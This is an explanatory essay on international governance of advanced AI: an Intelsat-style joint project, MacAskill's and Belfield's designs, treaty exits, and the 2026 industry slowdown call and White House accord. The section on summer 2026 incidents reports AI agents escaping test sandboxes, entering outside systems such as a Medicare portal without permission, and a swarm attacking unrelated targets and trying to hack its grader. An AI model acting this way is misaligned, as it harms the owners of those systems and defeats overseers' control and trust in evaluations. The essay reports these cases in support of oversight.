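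The staff would be the last safeguard, since anyone who saw something wrong could stop the training run and report it. But under the seventh feature, AI would take over more and more of their research, leaving fewer people who could notice a hidden loyalty or refuse an order.

Bostrom's shared kill switch would depend less on obedience. If Congress, the courts and several allied governments each held a key, the data centres would stop when enough of them withheld their signals, even if the president wanted to keep the centres running. Hastings-Woodhouse describes research on similar controls built into AI chips, though she wants them for checking compliance with treaties. One group thought it could build a convincing prototype in about 18 months of focused work, while RAND expected that developing and installing them might take several years. The government would need to install the controls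 before the project became powerful enough to refuse them.

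## A joint international project: Intelsat as a model for AGI

If allied governments held some of the keys to an American AGI project, they could also own part of it and vote on what it does. The closest precedent is probably Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to own a single global satellite network. The United States had most of the votes at first, but it needed some of its allies' votes for the most important decisions.

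### Why the United States shared its satellites

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended in a report a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States was already ahead.

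The United States could have built the system alone. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company created by a 1962 law, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other government had signed up. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, who recount this history in their March 2025 Forethought report on Intelsat, found no substantial pressure from allies to share the system.

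They think the US government shared the system mainly for its own purposes. It wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a way to bring American television and influence to developing countries before they turned to communism. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, the telephone company that carried almost all American international calls and was planning its own network.

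AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so its network would have needed many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. The network would mainly have served rich countries, because most calls were between the United States and Europe. The US government preferred geosynchronous satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. It helped to create a monopoly owned by many governments so that a single company would not have one.

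### How the votes worked

Each member of Intelsat paid a share of the estimated cost and held the same share of the satellites and the votes. The first shares reflected forecasts of each country's international telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, and 6.1 each for France and West Germany, but MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1.

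Members tried to agree unanimously, and usually did. When they couldn't, routine matters needed only a simple majority, which the United States held by itself. But for 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States held 61% of the votes, so these decisions needed at least 73.5%.

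If some European members opposed a contract that the United States wanted to award, the required voting margin could fall after 60 days without a decision. It dropped from 12.5 points to 8.5 for certain contracts, launches and budget items.

| Members in favour | Votes | Passes at first? | Passes after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
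| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. Together the three had 8.5 points, exactly enough for the United States, with their support, to overrule the whole of Europe after a two-month wait. Britain had 8.4 points, so its support alone would not have been enough.

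New members could not end the American veto either. The founders had to give up part of their shares to newcomers, but newcomers could take no more than 17 percent in total. The American share could therefore fall only from 61 percent to about 50.6 percent (83 percent of 61).

The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty provided for a second negotiation, by which time they expected the American lead to be smaller. That negotiation began in 1969, and the permanent terms took effect in 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board, however much it used the satellites. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. With 40 percent,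 the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, any 17 governors could outvote it.

### Rival systems and the sale of Intelsat

Under the temporary terms, members could not set up their own regional systems. The United States could enforce this because it controlled the rockets. A 1965 presidential directive prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States, and Europe had no rocket that could put a commercial communications satellite into geosynchronous orbit until Ariane in 1979.

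The permanent treaty was much weaker. A member that planned a separate international system had to consult the others first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The members' assembly then had six months to respond, but could only make recommendations. Systems built solely for national security were exempt.

Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Competition came from members' domestic satellites in the 1970s, from regional systems in the 1980s and from fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rates, so when competition pushed its prices down in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor countries too. Rich members stopped supporting it, and the end of the Cold War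 removed much of the United States' reason for having it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and SES, once a competitor, now owns it.

### The case for copying it

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat proves several governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Its voting rules gave the United States enough control to make joining worthwhile, while leaving its allies enough influence to justify paying for a share. The founders signed the treaty only two years after the American law that started the process, because a small group negotiated it and left the hardest questions for later. The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes.

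A joint project can also change which version of a technology people build. Intelsat chose geosynchronous satellites when AT&T would probably have chosen something else. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an AGI project could likewise fund safe and useful applications first and prohibit dangerous ones. They do not claim that a joint AGI project is the right choice, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN.

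The main weakness of the comparison is that the United States may have less reason to share AGI than it had to share satellites. Sharing satellites brought it prestige, and a telephone network is more useful when more countries belong to it, but AGI's military value may depend on other countries not having it. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that military uses will matter more for AGI than they did for satellites, and suggest giving full technical access only to a few close allies.

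They see the United States' greater dependence on its allies as a partly helpful difference. In the 1960s it needed them for radio frequencies and ground stations, but not for the satellites themselves. For AGI, it depends on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC to make advanced chips, which gives allies more bargaining power. But those allies could hold out for better terms, whereas the Europeans settled quickly in 1964 because they had no rival system to use as a threat.

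Intelsat is also poor evidence about how well a joint project would handle safety. Nobody feared that a communications satellite might escape human control, so Intelsat's board never had to stop a profitable project because it was too dangerous.

### MacAskill's design for an AGI project

MacAskill turned the Intelsat precedent into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible way to build it, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He also expects many of his details to be wrong.

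The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is important to it too, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join later.

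The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have no vote.

A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include which values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, which is just enough. Any four founders could block a major decision, and so could the United States by itself.

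The requirement that the founders agree may be the allies' only real protection. If companies bought all the shares on sale, and only the other 77 percent carried votes, the United States would have 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to reach two-thirds alone. But the draft treaty that MacAskill attached to his proposal omits the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The project would have a near-monopoly on the largest training runs. Its members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 needed, without the project's approval. They would also have to accept inspections to verify that the model could not do much AI research itself. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would get cheap access to its models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate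 their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused.

The project would hire one or more private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI, much as Intelsat hired satellite manufacturers. The project would own the resulting models. Other companies could train smaller models, buy non-voting shares in the project and sell products based on its AI.

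MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise have been, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that in return for more control over when to stop and start. This trade is risky if the United States, which would hold a majority, decides not to stop.

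### Keeping the largest member from taking over

Several of MacAskill's safeguards are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The Atomic Development Authority of 1946 would have relied on spreading out its plants in a similar way. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches, and the founders would encrypt the model weights and divide them among themselves, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

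Encryption would protect a model better in storage than in use, because chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Whoever controls the data centre might copy the weights at that point unless the hardware prevents it. MacAskill proposes the arrangement only if it is technically feasible.

He also copied Intelsat's use of temporary terms. Governments would negotiate permanent ones within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. This timing could hurt the allies. Intelsat's smaller members gained from waiting because the American lead was shrinking, but a country that controls AGI might be further ahead five years later. The allies should probably settle the permanent terms before AGI, when they would have much more to bargain with because the project would still need their chips and money.

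MacAskill thinks allies could use that leverage to get the United States to agree to a joint project, by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, or start their own AGI project. He concedes that such threats are far from current politics, and expects them to become plausible mainly if governments believe that superintelligence is close. Without that belief, the United States would have less to fear from going it alone, and the main attraction of a joint project would be sharing the cost.

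### Belfield's four institutions and "CERN for AI"

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a more gradual route to a joint project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions:

1. National regulators would assess the risks of large training runs before they started and could refuse to let a company release a model.
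2. An International AI Agency would bring these national rules into line and check that governments enforced them.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries with approved regulation to import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

All four institutions would rely on chips for enforcement. Belfield points out that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The first three institutions would regulate several developers, while the partnership would be a new developer itself.

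The partnership would begin with a pilot project to train one frontier model. If that went well, governments would pay for a larger computing cluster every year or two, and eventually the partnership could absorb the remaining companies and national projects. Belfield would not ban training runs outside the partnership, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps only to it. After using the chips, the partnership would pass them on to licensed companies. He estimates that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and warns that a single project would concentrate power and might innovate more slowly.

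People often call such a partnership a "CERN for AI". European governments created CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries, and training frontier models is becoming similarly expensive. But the name covers proposals for general AI research, for safety research alone, and for training frontier models. Belfield cites reports that the European Commission was considering up to €100 billion for AI research inspired by CERN. He thinks CERN is a poor model for building AGI because its physics has little military use, so rival countries can safely take part. He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and the United States has first access, although the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

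The proposals therefore differ on whether anyone else may build frontier models:

| Proposal | Other frontier developers | Effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Stop in member countries unless the project approves | One among members, but China could continue |
| Belfield's partnership, at first | Continue | One more |
| Belfield's partnership, later | Join, or lose access to the newest chips | Perhaps one among the allies |
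| CERN for AI that trains frontier models | Continue | One more |
| CERN for AI that only studies safety | Continue | No change |

An international project that leaves its competitors in business may make a race worse, at least for a while. In most of the race models, adding a developer increases the danger unless its rivals expect it to stay careful. A CERN for AI safety would avoid this problem, though its staff would still need access to other developers' frontier models.

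Belfield and MacAskill also disagree about how much say the allies should have. Belfield expects the United States to consult its partners but make the decisions itself, because voting could lead to deadlock. Unhappy allies could withdraw their money and chips, which would be a serious threat early on but a much weaker one after the project had built AGI. The formal votes in MacAskill's design would be more useful at that point.

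### Slow negotiations, spies and China

Intelsat took two years to go from law to treaty, and its permanent terms took another four to negotiate and bring into force. It is usually cited in reply to people who think governments would take too long to agree, but even two years would be a long time in AI, where the leading developer can change within months. Belfield's pilot would also have to wait for a new generation of chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. These delays matter less if governments start before they think AGI is close, although MacAskill expects them to be most willing when it is.

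A project with staff from many countries would also give spies more people to recruit. Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the Manhattan Project, was part of its British team. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He would put the computing clusters in the United States, protected by its security agencies, with intrusive background checks and windowless, sealed offices. Private companies are unlikely to adopt such measures unless their competitors have to do the same.

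A project housed entirely in one country is easier to guard but also easier for that country to take over. MacAskill accepts the added risk of attack that comes with more locations to give the other founding countries a physical check on the United States. Splitting the weights would offset some of that risk, because a spy in one capital could steal only part of a model. Four of his nine founding countries are outside the Five Eyes group and would need new arrangements for sharing secrets.

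Excluding China is a harder problem. Belfield would not let China join, because he considers the risk of theft unacceptable. He thinks a joint project would frighten China less than an American one, since a president could not easily persuade several allies to keep a surprise attack secret. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and could pass some of this information to China. These measures might reduce the danger of war, but China would still have strong reason to keep building its own models.

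MacAskill would invite China to join, though not as a founder. If it stayed outside and stopped training frontier models, it would get a share of the 10 percent of the project set aside for cooperative countries. Those countries would split half of that equally and half by population. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so it would get roughly 1 percent, compared with 52 percent for the United States. That seems a very small reward for a country whose models are only months behind the American ones. China could buy more shares if it joined, but the United States would still have a majority.

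A project led by the United Nations could treat China more equally. But MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible, require more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council. The United States avoided the United Nations in the 1960s for roughly these reasons.

### A body stronger than its members

Governments might also hesitate to create an organisation that could become more powerful than they are. Finke (2026) raises this problem in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* when discussing how a treaty that limits AI development should end. Finke imagines that China and NATO members have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and compares conditions under which they might raise the cap, including the creation of a global AI project.

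Finke sees advantages in such a project. It could end the race between developers, and governments could still restrict it as needed. But it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could be powerful compared with any single country that signed the treaty. Most governments would therefore be reluctant to create it. If the treaty kept its limits in place until governments created the project, the limits might last long after the danger had passed. And if the project had to include a particular country, that country could keep everyone else's limits in force by refusing to join.

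MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights partly address this concern, because the founders could use them to stop the project if it threatened them. They would have to act before the project's AI could get around the controls. The dangers also differ from founder to founder. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and half the data centres, so it would mostly be creating a body that it led. For New Zealand or the Netherlands, the greater danger might be a project that obeyed the United States.

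AGI may not make anyone so powerful, however. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes one scenario in which not much happens after a company or group of countries builds AGI, because progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. In that case the joint project would be less threatening, but there would also be less need for it.

Finke recommends a simpler ending for the treaty. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so the other members would have time to respond if a country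 outside the treaty started building one.

Intelsat's members could leave with three months' notice and take little of value with them. Such an exit would be harder to design for a joint AGI project, because a departing country would take engineers who knew how to build the project's models. If the United States left, it would also have half the data centres on its territory.

### What governments have agreed so far

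Researchers have proposed many international institutions for AI. One review counted 47 proposals (cited in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Governments have mostly adopted declarations and other nonbinding commitments. At the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, they warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but they did not limit who could build them.

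In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and others to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data centre, stop a training run or build a model. The panel could still help a later treaty, since countries are more likely to accept limits if they agree on the danger.

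Britain wants governments to go further in 2027, when it will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. In September, Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement (*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

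Britain calls its proposal the "Manchester Compact". It covers people's ability to step in, the reporting of incidents and safety checks by independent bodies, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The checks might not be enough to show that a model is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

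Britain plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That might make it easier to match the law to other countries' rules, but if the talks fail, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

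The Compact, which is still only a proposal, is closest to the first two of Belfield's institutions (national rules and international checks on them). It would not give governments shares in a common project or votes on what that project trained. If the G20 adopted the Compact in full, American and Chinese companies would still build their own frontier models, but they would have to tell outsiders more about what went wrong.

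## The September 2026 slowdown call and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of AI development. By the end of the month their companies had also signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. If rivals could agree to slow down, they would get the main safety benefit of a single developer, an end to the rush, without giving anyone a monopoly. But nothing they signed or said that month set a pace, and American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on one.

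### The incidents of summer 2026

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, often by writing and running code. Developers train and test them in a "sandbox", a computing environment that is supposed to be closed off from other people's systems. In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their agents had reached systems outside their sandboxes.

The most serious case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a swarm of agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The swarm also tried to hack the grader that judged their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

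Other companies had milder cases. Anthropic reported four in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta also disclosed an incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

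*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI saw the danger but could not get the company to act, which is the usual worry about a developer that sets its own standards.

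Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developer never intended. Amodei's forecast also depends on how quickly the agents' abilities grow, which is much harder for outsiders to judge.

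### What each company said

By "pacing", Amodei did not mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company would give outside specialists, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way.
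2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order in which the others responded:

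| Time in Washington | Who | What he said | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed the three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | No stock market listing in 2026 |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct, with details to work out | None |

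None of this was legally binding. Outsiders could at least check whether Anthropic kept its promise to give evaluators access. But nobody set a specific limit on the pace of development, such as a cap on computing power, a minimum time between models, or a level of capability at which training would stop. Without one, all four companies could say they were pacing the frontier while releasing models as quickly as before.

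Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Epoch AI estimated that lead at seven months on average. To gain a year or two, the United States would have to widen its lead, for example by restricting chip exports, or persuade China to slow down as well, and Amodei wanted it to try both.

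The second looked unlikely that autumn. President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both governments respond to an escaped agent, but it would not require either country to slow AI development.

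### Sacks's dare and Trump's "hoax"

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in the companies' favour.

This was a reasonable challenge, because no law stops a company from slowing down alone. But a company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still see little point in going first, because in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common limit.

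On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). His administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The vice president praised this policy in remarks covered by Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Congress was a greater threat to the companies. The midterm elections were 51 days away when Berkowitz wrote, some legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The timing makes that plausible, but it doesn't explain why the companies asked for limits on their own speed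 when they could have offered a smaller concession.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to it. If AI companies agreed to delay releasing better models, a court might well see this as limiting output, because customers would get less than they would have under competition.

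Safety is a difficult defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

Judges have some reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment for their cars. The carmakers settled without a trial. If the accusation was true, the public breathed dirtier air because of the agreement.

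An agreement on how to test models is much easier to defend legally than an agreement on how fast to build them. The speed limit is therefore the part of Amodei's plan that carries the most legal risk for the companies, but Gan's calculations suggest that it would also do the most good.

Amodei had recognized the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

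### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, mostly on 12 September, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

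Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "spin out of human control" if profit-making companies decided how to make it safe through private agreements. The two sides agree about the danger, at least in public, but disagree about who should set the rules.

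TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) describes the suit as a proposed class action, so the four plaintiffs would need a judge's approval to represent all the other subscribers. The companies had not responded publicly when Huamani reported the case the next day.

The plaintiffs have to prove there was an agreement. Four executives who praise the same essay in public have not obviously made one, and courts usually want more evidence than rivals behaving alike, so the claim about earlier coordination could be important. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. The companies would have a stronger defence if they had kept improving their models at the usual speed, because subscribers would then have lost very little.

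### An exemption, guidance or a law

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Until "real leadership arrives in Washington", they favour structured safety talks without an exemption. A cautious version might let engineers compare test methods and share incident details, but not discuss prices or release dates.

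Antitrust experts reached a similar view in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an exchange published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby. The Chamber asked them whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which states whether the department currently expects to challenge a planned agreement.

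The contributors gave different reasons for opposing an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that the technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies could easily change or withdraw their guidance. A third thought antitrust law was the wrong tool and argued that the government should regulate the major developers in advance, because they had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

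One expert cited the engineers' case to argue against ever weighing lost competition against safety. The expert argued that antitrust agencies have no special knowledge of AI safety, and that if they accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, other industries would offer their own reasons. By contrast, at least one contributor thought explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

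Guidance seems well suited to joint testing and incident reports, but less useful for limiting the speed of development. A business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, so it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing. An agreed limit on speed would probably need an act of Congress. Congress could instead impose the limit itself, which would also bind companies that did not want to join.

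### Doctorow's charge of relief from competition

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the technology writer Cory Doctorow (2026) says he thinks the companies fear one another rather than their products. He reasons that customers can easily switch chatbots, so a company that spends billions on a new model keeps them only until a rival releases a better one, and then has to spend billions again. He notes that many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Anthropic almost overnight after a major Claude update.

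He argues that the companies could escape only by agreeing not to compete. But such a pact would be illegal and would leave the market open to Chinese open-weight models, which he estimates are only four months behind. Fear of superintelligence could give the government a reason to permit the pact and protect the companies from Chinese competition.

Some of the evidence fits. Amodei did ask for a waiver, and he supports three bills meant to restrain China's progress in AI. In Gan's model, the speed that maximises the labs' joint profits is far safer than racing, so the companies would make the same request whether they were motivated by greed or caution. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the companies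 police themselves.

The best reply to Doctorow is what Amodei asked for. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. He also wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does. An industry trying to shield itself would normally want a single weak national law and protection from lawsuits.

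A speed limit that applied only to the leading companies would also help smaller competitors catch up. If the companies proposed a limit that locked in everyone's current position or kept newcomers out, Doctorow's explanation would be much more plausible. Whatever the companies might gain from slowing down, the agents did break into other people's systems.

### What the companies signed on 29 September

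The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has six corporate signatories: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino describes four layers of controls that companies building and using frontier models should have:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
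2. *An internal check.* A team within the company tests whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
3. *An external check.* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

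The reports therefore go to the company's own directors, and how useful that is depends on who chooses the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who displeased him. At Anthropic, the founders' share elects three of the seven directors. Auditors could better resist a chief executive if their reports also went to a regulator or the public.

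A company that broke its promise under the accord would pay no fine and lose no licence. Skipping the audits would not in itself break any law, though a company that lied to customers about them might face a case for deception. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also said that AI companies should police themselves.

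The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. A president's approval does not exempt such meetings from antitrust law, so the companies would have to limit them to subjects like test methods. The accord leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

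### Did anyone slow down?

In the week after the slowdown call, OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure sandbox and the company paused training for a second time, Fortune reported on 26 September. OpenAI was responding to an accident, not adopting the steadier pace that Altman had endorsed, but it still lost time by pausing.

Three days later OpenAI announced a personal assistant and other products designed to let AI work more independently and for longer. Altman had said the company would not list its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Staying private would spare OpenAI some pressure from the stock market, but the investment would still give it plenty of money to race its competitors.

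Anthropic kept its one checkable promise, which was to bring in embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that they had begun work. But Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after his first essay. The extra checks may have made these models safer. Amodei wrote that "now everything is happening faster" and did not describe a slowdown in the industry.

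By then he was asking for legislation, whereas in September he had asked companies to agree on common limits with the government's support. His outline had five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the outline voluntarily.

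Amodei still expects some good practices to spread without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. The accord modestly supports this idea of a race to the top, because it includes outside evaluators and came 17 days after Anthropic promised to admit them. But an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

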